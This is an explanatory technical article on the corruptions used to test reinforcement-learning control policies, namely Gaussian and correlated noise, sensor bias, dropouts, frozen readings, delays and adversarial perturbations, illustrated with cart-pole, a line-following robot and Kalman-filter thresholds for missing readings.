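# Choosing observation corruptions for robustness tests of control policies: Gaussian noise, sensor dropouts, delays and adversarial perturbations

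## What counts as corrupting a control policy's observations?

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. A walking robot's policy, for instance, takes in joint angles and body tilt many times a second and returns a command for each motor. In reinforcement learning, a program finds such a rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator where every reading is exact and on time. Readings from physical sensors carry noise, go missing or arrive late, and an attacker may alter them. Engineers therefore run robustness tests, in which they corrupt the readings on purpose and measure how much worse the policy performs.

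Most such tests only add random noise. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of robustness tests, offers noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution as its default random disturbance. *MEMBOT* (2025), a study of robots with intermittent sensing, found that most earlier work either assumed noisy but unbroken readings or tested synthetic noise without lasting outages. Whether a policy that passes a noise test will also cope with a dead or delayed sensor is partly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "robust" and "predict" mean. Researchers use both words in several senses, so they can disagree about a result even when they agree on all its numbers.

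### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is a pole hinged to a cart that runs along a track. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a widely used simulator, describes the state as four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step the policy pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from upright, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version). The return is the total reward of an episode, so here it equals the number of steps the episode lasted. During training, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, which makes the return r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + … For evaluation, many papers use the plain average instead, according to Dulac-Arnold,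 Mankowitz and Hester (2019) in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*.

An observation is what the policy receives. In cart-pole, this is all four numbers of the state. Larger simulators also have internal quantities that no sensor reports. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) still use "state" and "observation" interchangeably because they consider the reported part enough to control the robot. That is harmless while the sensors work, but once they fail, the two words need separate meanings. The true state is then whatever the sensors would have reported in working order.

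The policy chooses each push from the current reading, and the push changes the next reading. An error in one reading can therefore affect later ones, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. Suppose the pole leans 1° to the right. A sensible policy would push the cart right, back under the pole. But if noise shifts the angle reading by 3°, so that it shows a lean of 2° to the left, the policy pushes left. The pole then leans further right, and the situation is worse at the next step even if the next reading is accurate.

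An altered observation leaves the physical system untouched and changes the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. If the pole is at 8° to the right, the same 3° error gives a reading of 5° to the right and, most likely, the same push. In *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021) therefore measure the share of steps at which the policy picks the action it would have picked from the clean reading.

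### The general form of a corruption

Write s(t) for the true state at step t and o(t) for the reading that reaches the policy. Every corruption of the observations then has the form

o(t) = C( s(t), s(t−1), …, s(0); ξ(t); π )

where C is the corruption, ξ(t) stands for chance and π is the policy. Most families leave some of these slots empty. Gaussian noise uses the present state and chance: o(t) = s(t) + n(t), with n(t) a random draw of mean zero. A delay of d steps uses only the past: o(t) = s(t−d). An adversary needs the policy as well, because it searches for the change that this particular policy handles badly.

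At each step, Yang and colleagues corrupt the reading with some probability and otherwise leave it clean, so severity depends on both how often readings are corrupted and how strongly. Their Gaussian noise has the same variance as the recorded states, so a corrupted reading contains as much noise as signal, while the readings before and after it may be clean. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of training methods and tests, includes a test that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to every reading at every step. Both tests use Gaussian noise, so that label alone does not specify a test. Chen and colleagues therefore specify each disturbance by where in the loop it occurs, the quantity it affects, how it arises, its magnitude, how often it changes and its random seed.

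### Four properties that separate the families

The most obvious property of a corruption is the size of the error, which has to be measured against the scale of each reading. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to all four cart-pole readings, that standard deviation is about 4% of the distance the cart may move from the centre. For the pole's angle, which the simulator reports in radians, it is nearly half of the 12° at which the episode ends. Chen and colleagues offer a variant that scales the noise to the spread of each reading.

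Errors of equal size can differ in how long they last. Chen and colleagues redraw Gaussian noise at each step but draw a sensor bias once and hold it for the whole episode. A policy that averages three successive readings cuts independent noise by a factor of √3 and adds some lag, but the averaging does not reduce a bias. The difference is larger in closed loop. With independent noise, a wrong push and the right one after it roughly cancel. But an angle sensor that reads 2° too far to one side leads the policy to balance the pole around a false upright, and the cart must keep accelerating to hold the pole at that constant lean.

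A bias, however, leaves all the information in place, since anyone who knows the offset can subtract it, whereas a dropout loses the reading. Yang and colleagues simulate a black-out by setting the reading to zero. In cart-pole this is worse than a blank, because four zeros are also a legitimate reading, describing a motionless cart at the centre of the track with the pole exactly upright. A policy without memory therefore cannot tell a dead sensor from a perfect balance. With a delay, every reading eventually arrives intact. At any moment the policy is missing only what happened in the last d steps, which it could in principle work out from the old reading and its own recent pushes.

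Finally, a corruption may or may not depend on the policy. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) builds this distinction into its testing software, where an attack takes the policy as one of its inputs. An evaluator can therefore test ten policies on the same sequence of noise draws, but an attack computes a different sequence of changes for each policy, even at the same budget. The attacker need not be a person. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) adopts a formal model by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker can be a process in the environment.

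| Family | Reading at step t | Size of the error | Persistence | Information lost | Depends on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | s(t) + n(t) | Typical size set by the standard deviation; no upper limit | None when each step brings a new draw | Some; averaging recovers part of it | No |
| Dropout | Zero or a blank, with some probability | With zeros, as large as the value they replace | None if losses are independent; long in an outage | All of the lost reading | No |
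| Frozen reading | The value at the last working step | Starts small, then changes as the system moves | Until the sensor recovers | Everything since the freeze | No |
| Observation delay | s(t−d) | The distance the system moves in d steps | As long as the delay lasts, often the whole episode | The last d steps, until they arrive | No |
| Adversarial perturbation | s(t) + δ(t), with δ(t) no larger than ε | At most ε | Up to the adversary | Varies with ε and the attack | Yes |

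The "no" in the last column means only that the corruption rule does not depend on the policy, though the resulting error may. A late or frozen angle reading is nearly right if the policy holds the pole almost still, and badly wrong if it swings the pole back and forth.

The types of corruption in different rows can also overlap. Yang and colleagues define a frozen frame as the previous reading, which for a single step is the same as a one-step delay. The two differ only if the fault continues, because the frozen reading then stays at its first value. Similarly, if a controller replaces a lost reading with the last good one, the dropout becomes a frozen reading.

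### Where action delay fits

Gu and colleagues sort disturbances by where they enter the control loop. An action delay enters between the policy and the environment, so it corrupts the actions but not the observations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) suggest simulating it with a queue that holds each requested action for n steps before it reaches the machine. Chen and colleagues use a similar method, in which the cart at step t would receive the push that the policy chose at step t−d.

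Evaluators test action delay alongside corruptions of the readings because it also makes the policy act on outdated information. If an action is delayed by d steps, the reading it was based on is d steps old when the action takes effect. In some settings, action delay and observation delay are equivalent, and on a physical robot they are hard to separate. The camera-guided robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a delay of about 30 milliseconds between sensor and computer, plus 5 for processing and 5 for the policy's calculation.

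### Tested on a corruption, or trained on it

That robot's policies had trained without any deliberate variation in delay, so the experiment measured test-time robustness, meaning performance under a corruption absent from training. With a total delay of 40 milliseconds, the robot moved smoothly. When the experimenters raised the calculation delay to 60 milliseconds, it jittered and performance dropped substantially. The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gives a simple score for such tests, the trained policy's average return across K disturbed environments. Chen and colleagues likewise freeze each policy before testing it, and Mohan and colleagues attack policies after training.

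The alternative is to train the policy under the corruption and then measure its return under the same corruption. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do this by default in their 2020 benchmark, arguing that a real machine has no separate training environment. They run 30,000 episodes with the disturbance and report the mean return over the last 100. Yang and colleagues also train and test their baseline on corrupted readings. The baseline is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each possible action.

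A high score for trained-in robustness shows that the corrupted readings still hold enough information for the task and that the algorithm managed to use it. A high score for test-time robustness shows that the policy copes with something it wasn't prepared for. For example, a policy trained with the 2° bias learns a different upright, while a policy trained without it may run the cart off the track. Both kinds of result are called robustness. Yang and colleagues and Mohan and colleagues test DQN on the same lunar-landing game, but their scores measure different kinds.

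A corruption can be unfamiliar even to a policy that trained on the same family, because the severity may differ. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) describes a policy that trained with 10% of its sensors missing, which left about 103 working on average and rarely fewer than about 80. It controlled the plasma poorly under much heavier sensor loss, and no method of choosing which sensors to keep could fix this. Complete readings were unfamiliar to policies that had trained with half or more of the sensors missing, and these policies did best with fewer than the full 114 sensors.

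Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this with their own network, which was trained with labels marking each corrupted reading. After training with 10% of readings corrupted, it scored 182.8 when 30% were corrupted in testing, against a target of 195. After training at 30%, it reached 195 at every test rate from 10% to 40% and scored 185.7 at 50%.

### What it would mean for one test to predict another

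The claim that a noise test predicts a dropout test may be a claim about cross-family transfer, meaning that training against one family of corruptions helps under the other. Yang and colleagues trained a version of their network on cart-pole with either Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations, at a rate of 20%. Each policy scored about 195 on the family it had trained on and about 154 on the other. When either kind could occur, the scores fell to 96 and 105, and training on both brought them back to 195. The scores of 154 may reflect partial transfer, but the comparison includes no policy trained on clean readings, so it can't show whether training against noise raised the adversarial score to 154 or left it unchanged.

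An evaluator who has to pick the best of ten finished controllers needs rank agreement, meaning that the two families put the policies in the same order. Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, Chen and colleagues found that the best one differed between the two tests. A method that trains against an adversary did best under disturbed observations, while one that trains in simulators with varied physics did best under delayed execution.

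The most demanding claim concerns the size of the loss, such as how much return a policy will lose under delay if it loses 20% under noise. Anyone who must guarantee a minimum return needs to know this, but the question is not well posed until the evaluator specifies both severities, because the standard deviation of the noise and the number of steps of delay have no common unit. An evaluator can make the two losses match, or differ tenfold, by changing one severity. The claim therefore needs whole curves of return against severity, or a rule for treating two severities as equal.

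None of the three guarantees another. If noise training added 50 steps to every cart-pole policy's return under dropout, that would be transfer, but the policies' order under noise could still be unrelated to their order under dropout. The rankings could also agree without transfer: policies with better memory might do best under both corruptions, even if training on noise didn't improve any policy's return under dropout. And two tests can rank ten policies identically while one lowers each policy's return by about 5% and the other lowers it by 60% to 90%.

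## What does a Gaussian noise test measure?

In a Gaussian noise test, the policy receives

o(t) = s(t) + n(t), where each component of n(t) comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

About two thirds of the errors are smaller than σ, and about one in twenty is larger than 2σ. "Gaussian" refers to this distribution of error sizes. The noise is also white, because the error at each step is drawn independently of all earlier ones. Noise can have either property without the other, although most tests combine them.

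The test is popular partly because it is easy to run. It takes one line of code, requires no knowledge of how the policy works, and has a single parameter, σ, which an evaluator can raise while plotting the return. It also has a physical basis, because electronic noise is often the sum of many small independent disturbances, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations*, simulate a gyroscope with white noise of 0.1° per second, a figure they take from gyroscope experiments.

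*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) tested learned policies by adding increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the screens of Atari games. Policies from algorithms that search for a policy directly lost a smaller share of their noise-free scores than policies from algorithms that estimate the value of each action. But the value-based policies had higher noise-free scores, so it was unclear which group was more robust.

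The method has changed little since. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on eight simulated robot tasks, using the same σ for every sensor, with values between 0.02 and 0.10. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test from Robust Gymnasium in which a simulated two-legged runner, trained on clean readings, lost much of its return at both σ = 0.10 and σ = 0.15. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a rule for controlling the flow around a cylinder lost only about 5% of its benefit at σ = 0.10. The noise amounted to 59% of the natural scale of the lift force, the only signal the rule reads.

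The same σ can therefore be a severe test for one policy and a mild one for another, just as it can be severe for cart-pole's angle reading and mild for its position reading. The alternative is to set σ separately for each sensor. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot hand with noise of 0.01 radians on joint angles, 0.10 radians per second on joint velocities and 1 centimetre on the positions of the objects it holds. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) sets 0.001 for a drone's position and velocity readings and 0.002 for its orientation and rotation rate.

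### Why a closed loop tolerates white noise

Independent errors tend to cancel. Their variances add, so the sum of m errors has a standard deviation of σ√m, and their average has one of σ/√m. Averaging 25 readings therefore reduces the noise to a fifth. A policy with memory can learn to average its readings, but even a policy without memory benefits from averaging, because the physical system responds to the accumulated effect of many actions.

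Consider a robot that should follow a painted line. Let x(t) be its distance from the line, and suppose that at each step it moves back by a fraction k of the distance its camera reports. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) + n(t)) = (1 − k)·x(t) − k·n(t).

Each error is multiplied by k when it enters the robot's position, then by 1 − k at every later step. About half of the new errors have the opposite sign and partly cancel it. In the long run, the variance V of the robot's position satisfies V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = σ²·k/(2 − k). With k = 0.1 this is σ²/19, so camera noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres gives the robot's position a standard deviation of only 2.3 centimetres. The robot stores no old readings, so the averaging happens in its position.

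This cancellation is also a problem in robot training, where many algorithms add white noise to a robot's actions so that it tries new movements. According to *Fade to... Red?* (2026), the perturbations cancel over time, so the robot rarely gets far from what it already does. The usual remedy is noise whose successive values are similar, which moves the robot further from its existing behavior.

### Errors that last

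Averaging does not reduce a constant bias. Suppose the camera is slightly crooked, so that every reading is wrong by the same amount b. In the equation above, x settles where x = (1 − k)·x − k·b, so x = −b. The robot follows a path parallel to the painted line, and no choice of k changes the offset.

Many sensor errors lie between white noise and a constant bias. They change, but slowly. A simple model is

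n(t) = ρ·n(t−1) + σ·√(1 − ρ²)·ξ(t),

where ξ(t) is a fresh standard normal draw and ρ is the correlation between one step and the next. The square root keeps the overall standard deviation at σ. For long averages, the variance is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With ρ = 0.9 that factor is 19, so 190 readings are worth about ten independent ones. Short averages hardly help at all. Averaging three readings removes 42% of white noise but only 4% of this correlated noise.

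The table gives the line-following robot's typical distance from the line under three errors of equal size. It also shows how many steps the robot needs to correct 90% of a sideways push when its camera works perfectly.

| Fraction corrected per step (k) | White noise, σ = 10 cm | Correlated noise, σ = 10 cm, ρ = 0.9 | Constant bias, 10 cm | Steps to correct 90% of a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 cm | 7.1 cm | 10 cm | 22 |
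| 0.5 | 5.8 cm | 9.4 cm | 10 cm | 4 |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 1 |
| 1.5 | 17.3 cm | 10.7 cm | 10 cm | 4 |

White noise clearly separates the four controllers by how sharply they react to a single reading, while the bias does not separate them at all. For the controller that overcorrects (k = 1.5), white noise is the most harmful of the three errors. Lasting errors are therefore worse for controllers that rely on errors cancelling out, but not for every controller.

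*VLD* (2025), a study of robot navigation, uses correlated noise because policies with memory combine readings over time. At each step, the noise is nine tenths of its previous value plus a new draw with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because this update omits the square root in the formula above, the noise builds up to a standard deviation of about 0.23, more than twice the stated 0.1.

A sensor can also drift, meaning that its bias wanders. Zhang and colleagues model all three faults for the gyroscope, which measures how fast the satellite is turning. They use white noise and a constant bias, both typically 0.1° per second, and a drifting bias that starts at zero and takes a small random step every tenth of a second. If a controller worked out the satellite's orientation by adding up these readings, after one minute the white noise would cause a typical error of about a quarter of a degree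 and the constant bias an error of 6°. The strongest of their three drift settings, 0.01, would cause an error of about 2.7° if that setting is in the same units, although the drifting bias would still be smaller than 0.1° per second.

### Five disturbance shapes on cart-pole

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested how much the shape of a disturbance matters. They trained policies with four algorithms on a version of cart-pole in which the policy chooses how hard to push. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are general-purpose methods. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the policy against an opponent that learns to destabilise the system, and RAP extends this to a population of opponents. Training included no disturbances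 other than those from these opponents.

The researchers then applied five disturbances to the finished policies:

- white noise;
- a step, which is an offset that appears two steps into the episode and stays;
- an impulse, which is an offset that lasts only two steps;
- a sawtooth wave, which climbs steadily, drops back at once and repeats;
- a triangle wave, which climbs and descends at the same rate.

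They injected each disturbance in turn into the observations, into the force applied by the policy, and into the physics as a force on the top of the pole. Each step scored exp(−cost), where the cost grows with the squared distance from the goal and the squared effort, so a perfect step scores 1. They averaged this score over the steps of each episode (at most 250) and over 25 episodes.

White noise on the readings did little harm to any of the four policies. A companion article, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), illustrates the test at a standard deviation of 0.15, which is almost 9° for the pole's angle. The impulse had no significant effect even at very high values. The step did much more damage than white noise, and the score fell steeply once a policy could no longer balance the pole. All four scores quickly dropped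 to zero under the sawtooth wave, and they dropped at even lower amplitudes under the triangle wave.

This is roughly what we would expect from averaging. White noise cancels out, and an impulse ends before the pole has moved far, but a step or a slow wave makes the policy repeat the same mistake many times in a row. The waves may also have contained a constant bias. According to Glossop, each wave ran in one direction from its starting value, upwards for the cart's position and velocity readings and downwards for the pole's angle and angular velocity. A wave that runs from zero to a peak and back averages half the peak. The experiment therefore cannot separate the damage caused by the slow variation from the damage caused by the bias.

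The effect also depended on where the disturbance was applied. All four policies handled white noise on their actions well, and PPO kept a nearly ideal score under a constant extra push of up to 5 newtons. White noise in the physics lowered every score roughly in proportion to the noise's strength. The two algorithms that train against opponents had no consistent advantage.

The comparison between the four algorithms is less reliable than the comparison between the disturbance shapes. Glossop and colleagues divided each episode's return by its number of steps, so a policy that failed quickly could still score well. The companion article reports that this raised SAC's score in some tests. It also lists RARL as the best policy under white noise on actions, whereas the paper lists RAP. Every test episode also began from the same state. These problems are too small to explain why scores stayed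 intact under white noise but fell to near zero under the waves.

Severity can't be compared directly across the tests, because the experimenters chose a separate range of strengths for each test, from easy to impossible, and σ and wave amplitude are different measures of size. The results show that the policies had a weakness the white-noise test did not reveal, but not how many times worse a triangle wave is than white noise of equal size.

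### Training on noisy readings

White noise on the readings does little harm at test time, but adding it during training did not make policies more robust. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with various levels of this noise and tested the resulting policies at various levels. The score fell to nearly zero as soon as training included any noise on the readings. They suggest that the policies failed to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time. Longer training did not help with noise in the physics, but they did not try it with noisy readings, where it might have helped.

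Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up with SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks. Mild noise on the readings strongly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, whereas noise on the actions mattered only at higher levels. They point out that some loss of performance is inevitable because a noisy reading no longer reveals the full state. But periodically resetting the network's weights, which is meant to keep the network able to learn, improved the results on those two tasks, and it helped more as the noise increased. A reset gives the policy no extra information about the state, so part of the original loss must have come from the learning process. At σ = 0.05 on the humanoid walking task, however, resetting no longer made a difference.

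Policies can learn to work with noisy observations, despite the near-total failure on cart-pole. With the help of labels, the network of Yang and colleagues reached its target score on cart-pole after training with Gaussian noise. Pei and colleagues trained policies with memory to control a robot hand, adding noise to every reading, and these policies later worked on a physical hand. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), a simulated robot learned to navigate with independent noise on each of 64 laser distance readings. Two methods that imitate the robot's own earlier successes failed as the noise grew, while a variant that also learns from failures kept making progress.

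Policies can also become less sensitive to noise without training on it. Glossop and colleagues trained a version of PPO on cart-poles with widely varying pole lengths and masses. When they added noise to both readings and actions, this version's typical error was 0.35, against 2.5 for ordinary PPO. The ordinary PPO results had a spread of about ±6, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the difference.

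### Later tests with bias and drift

More recent work has compared white noise and lasting errors on harder tasks. Pei and colleagues trained a robot hand with white noise of 1 centimetre on object positions and tested it under both kinds of error. In the task of putting a cap on a marker pen, the full policy earned a reward of 1,280 under its training conditions, 964 with white noise of 3 centimetres, and 671 with a constant offset of 3 centimetres on top of the usual noise. The offset lowered the reward almost twice as much as white noise of the same nominal size. In a syringe task, larger offsets made the policy do worse than one that received no information about the objects.

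This comparison favours white noise in one respect, because the policy had trained with weaker noise of the same kind but never with a constant offset. A policy trained with random offsets might have learned to detect and correct them, for instance when its fingers touched the cap earlier than expected.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, explains why training on white noise may give little protection against an offset. The policies in this study learned to copy human demonstrations in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object, and the training data contained white noise on the object's position. In the demonstrations, the arm was always heading for the object, so the arm's own position was a clue to where the object was. The policies learned to combine this clue with the noisy reading, which received a weight of

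α = V/(V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the clue. With noise of 12 millimetres, some policies reacted to a change in the reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained on clean data.

A policy that discounts its sensor by three quarters can discount a constant offset by less than that, because once the policy is in control, the arm goes where the policy sends it. If the reading is 10 millimetres off, the arm begins to drift towards the wrong place, and its position then seems to confirm the wrong reading. Until the gripper touches something, the situation is indistinguishable from one in which the object really has moved 10 millimetres. All 15 policies that met the study's criteria followed a constant offset more closely than α would suggest, and eight followed it fully.

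The same problem has appeared on hardware. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to dance in simulation with the standard white noise added to its readings. Legged robots estimate their own position from their movements, and these estimates drift. The policy had learned to rely on its position estimate, because white noise never keeps the estimate far from the true position for long. On stage, the robot followed the drifting estimate sideways, and it fell during a dance with long stretches on one leg. In response, the developers added drift and offsets to the training noise. Their hardware evidence for this fix is a comparison of two successive versions of the policy.

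Controllers that do not learn by trial and error have the same weakness. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests controllers that plan ahead with a model of the system, and gradually distorts their sensor readings from step 300. A standard controller settled into a persistent tracking error. A robust version stayed within its constraints but could not remove the error. The controller that recovered kept updating its model of how the readings relate to the state.

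### How to read a good score

A good Gaussian score is evidence that the policy does not overreact to individual readings, or that it has learned to average them. The controller in the last row of the table turns 10 centimetres of noise into 17 centimetres of wandering. A controller like that would fail with almost any physical sensor, and the test detects the problem with little effort.

But a policy can also score well by reacting slowly. The most noise-tolerant robot in the table needs 22 steps to correct a push that another corrects in one. A policy that ignores a sensor is perfectly robust to noise on it. The version of Pei and colleagues' policy that receives no object positions would lose nothing under any amount of noise on those positions, yet it scores only 338 on the marker task. The method of You and colleagues, which had the best average score under noise on their eight tasks,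 is designed to favour regular movements that depend less on the latest reading. It also did well on clean readings, so in that case tolerating noise did not mean doing the task poorly. To check whether a policy's noise tolerance comes with poor task performance or slow reactions, an evaluator can report the clean return next to the noisy one and measure how quickly the policy recovers from a push.

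The evaluator can also check whether the tolerance depends on cancellation by keeping σ fixed and repeating the test with ρ = 0.9 in the formula for correlated noise, which takes one more line of code. The evaluator then repeats it with a constant offset of size σ in each direction. If the return holds under white noise but collapses under the other two, the policy was relying on errors that cancel. If it holds under all three, the policy can tolerate errors of that size, brief or lasting, as long as they are random or constant. An adversary with the same typical error size could still choose the sign and timing of each error to exploit the policy's weaknesses. These tests also provide little evidence about what the policy does when a reading is missing, because the sensor always returns one.

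## What do sensor dropouts and frozen readings test?

A sensor that has lost power or its radio link returns nothing, so an evaluator who simulates this fault must choose what value the policy receives instead, how many sensors fail together and how long the outage lasts. Two tests can remove the same share of readings but differ in all three choices, so a policy may pass one easily and fail the other.

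### What replaces a lost reading

The simplest replacement for a missing reading is zero, which in cart-pole looks like perfect balance. For a walking robot, a head height of zero would mean it is lying on the floor. Many policies also rescale their readings so that zero stands for the average value, so inserting the zero after rescaling is a different test from inserting it before.

The damage also depends on the actions available. In the standard cart-pole, the policy must push left or right at every step. A policy without memory or randomness always responds to the same reading with the same push, so it pushes in one direction throughout a blackout. With the simulator's standard masses and lengths, about nine identical pushes tip a perfectly upright pole past the 12° limit. If the policy can also choose how hard to push, a well-trained one would respond to four zeros with almost no force,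 and a motionless pole leaning 1° would take about 40 steps to reach the limit. A ten-step blackout is therefore long enough to tip the pole past the limit in the standard version, but does little harm when the policy can vary its force.

A frozen reading starts out nearly correct. If the pole leaned right when the sensors froze, the policy pushes right, which helps for a step or two but does harm once the pole has swung through upright. For a policy without memory or randomness, freezing all the readings has the same effect as repeating the last action. A freeze is also harder to detect than a blank because every frozen value is plausible. The best clue is an exact repeat, since physical sensors are slightly noisy and rarely return the same number twice, but only a policy with memory can notice one.

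A third option is to add an input that is 1 when the reading has arrived and 0 when it is missing. This flag distinguishes a missing reading from a real reading of zero. It must be added before training because a finished policy has no input for it. The flag doesn't restore the lost information, so a policy without memory still can't determine which way the pole leans when the angle is missing.

Dropping one sensor tests whether a policy can use the others to make up for it, which is sometimes possible. If cart-pole's angular velocity goes missing, a policy with memory can work it out from two successive angles. If the angle goes missing, the policy can add the angular velocities to the last known angle, although the errors accumulate. Dropping all four readings tests whether the policy can predict the state using only earlier readings, its own pushes since then, and some knowledge of how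 the cart and pole move.

### Scattered losses and long outages

The easiest way to simulate dropouts is to decide independently at each step whether the reading gets through. Physical faults tend to last longer than the dropouts this produces. A radio link that has just dropped a message is likely to drop the next one too, because the obstacle or interference is still there.

The usual model for sensor outages is a Markov chain with two states, working and failed. At each step, a working link fails with probability p, and a failed one recovers with probability q. Wu, Shi and colleagues use this model in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) and give its main properties. In the long run, the link loses a fraction p/(p + q) of the readings. Outage lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/q steps.

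An evaluator can therefore hold the share of lost readings at 10% and change only the length of the outages. With independent losses, the probability of losing five readings in a row from a given step is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. With outages that last five steps on average (q = 0.2), it is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.041, roughly 4,000 times higher. The table shows the effect on a 500-step cart-pole episode. In every row the policy loses about 50 readings.

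| Loss pattern (10% of readings) | Outages per episode | Outages of 5 steps or more | Outages of 9 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses (average outage 1.1 steps) | 45 | 0.0045 | Less than 0.000001 |
| Bursts averaging 5 steps | 10 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Bursts averaging 10 steps | 5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

A memoryless policy that keeps pushing one way topples an upright pole in roughly nine steps. It will practically never face an outage that long if losses are independent, but if they come in bursts it will face one or two in every episode and would probably fail. A report that gives only "10% dropout" omits how long the outages last, which determines the result.

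### How long a prediction can replace a sensor

Control engineers usually handle missing sensor readings with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the system's state. At each step, it predicts the next state from a model of the system, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. If no reading arrives, it keeps the uncorrected prediction. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli et al., 2004) works out how many missing readings the filter can tolerate.

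Take a system with a single state variable that follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is a small random disturbance. If a is larger than 1, any deviation grows by that factor at each step, as the lean of a falling pole does. An error in the estimate grows in the same way while readings are missing, so n losses in a row multiply its variance by about a²ⁿ. If each reading goes missing independently with probability ℓ, the chance of n losses in a row is ℓⁿ. Runs of length n therefore contribute about (ℓa²)ⁿ to the average variance. The sum over all n is finite only if ℓa² is below 1, so the estimation error stays bounded only if

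ℓ < 1/a².

In Sinopoli and colleagues' version of the result, the share of readings that arrive must exceed 1 − 1/a². In their example a is −1.25, so the critical share is 36%. In their simulations, the estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived but not when 40% did.

For systems with several state variables, a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing motion, and 1/a² is an upper limit on the tolerable loss. The limit is exact if each reading gives the full state or if only one motion grows. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) later gave the exact value for a much wider class of linear systems. If disturbances die out by themselves, the error stays bounded even when every reading is lost. A policy for such a system can do well in a dropout test even if it cannot handle dropouts.

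With bursts, the condition changes. Once an outage has begun, it continues with probability 1 − q at each step, so this number takes the place of ℓ. Wu and colleagues show that when each reading reveals the full state, the error at the end of outages stays bounded exactly when

a²(1 − q) < 1.

This condition depends on how long outages last and not on the failure rate p, which sets how often they start. With a = 1.25, the average burst has to be shorter than about 2.8 steps, so the filter can tolerate independent losses of 60% but not a 10% loss in bursts that average five steps. When one reading reveals only part of the state, the filter needs several readings to recover from an outage, and then the failure rate matters too.

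In cart-pole, a small lean grows by about 8% per step, so if small random pushes disturbed the pole, a filter that received all four readings could tolerate independent losses of up to about 86%, or bursts averaging up to about seven steps. The bursts in the middle row of the table are within this limit, and those in the last row exceed it.

Staying below these thresholds does not guarantee success, because a bounded error can still be large enough for the pole to fall. The thresholds also depend on how one measures the error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the average squared error and the average absolute error have different critical probabilities. By the reasoning above, each lost reading multiplies the absolute error by a and the squared error by a², so with a = 1.25 the average absolute error stays finite up to a loss of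 80%, compared with 64% for the average squared error. At loss rates between 64% and 80%, a few very long outages dominate the average squared error, while the typical error may be modest.

An evaluator can still use the threshold to avoid tests that nothing could pass. In a linear system with Gaussian disturbances, no other method has a smaller average squared error than this filter, so beyond the threshold no learned policy could keep track of the state either. But a learned policy may fail long before that point, because the filter is given a correct model of the system and information about which readings arrived. Most learned policies have to learn a model from experience and never receive that information.

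### Flickering Atari screens

A well-known dropout test in reinforcement learning comes from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. They wanted to know whether a network with memory copes better with incomplete information, but the Atari games researchers used at the time were fully observable from the last four screens. So they made Pong flicker by obscuring the whole screen with a probability of 0.5 at each step. Later work adopted the method, including *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2017), which describes the obscured screens as entirely black.

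Hausknecht and Stone compared an ordinary deep Q-network, which receives a fixed number of recent screens, with a version that receives only the current screen and uses a recurrent layer to carry information from step to step. When trained on flickering Pong, the recurrent version played well, even though a single screen never shows how fast the ball is moving. An ordinary network that received the last ten screens was a workable alternative.

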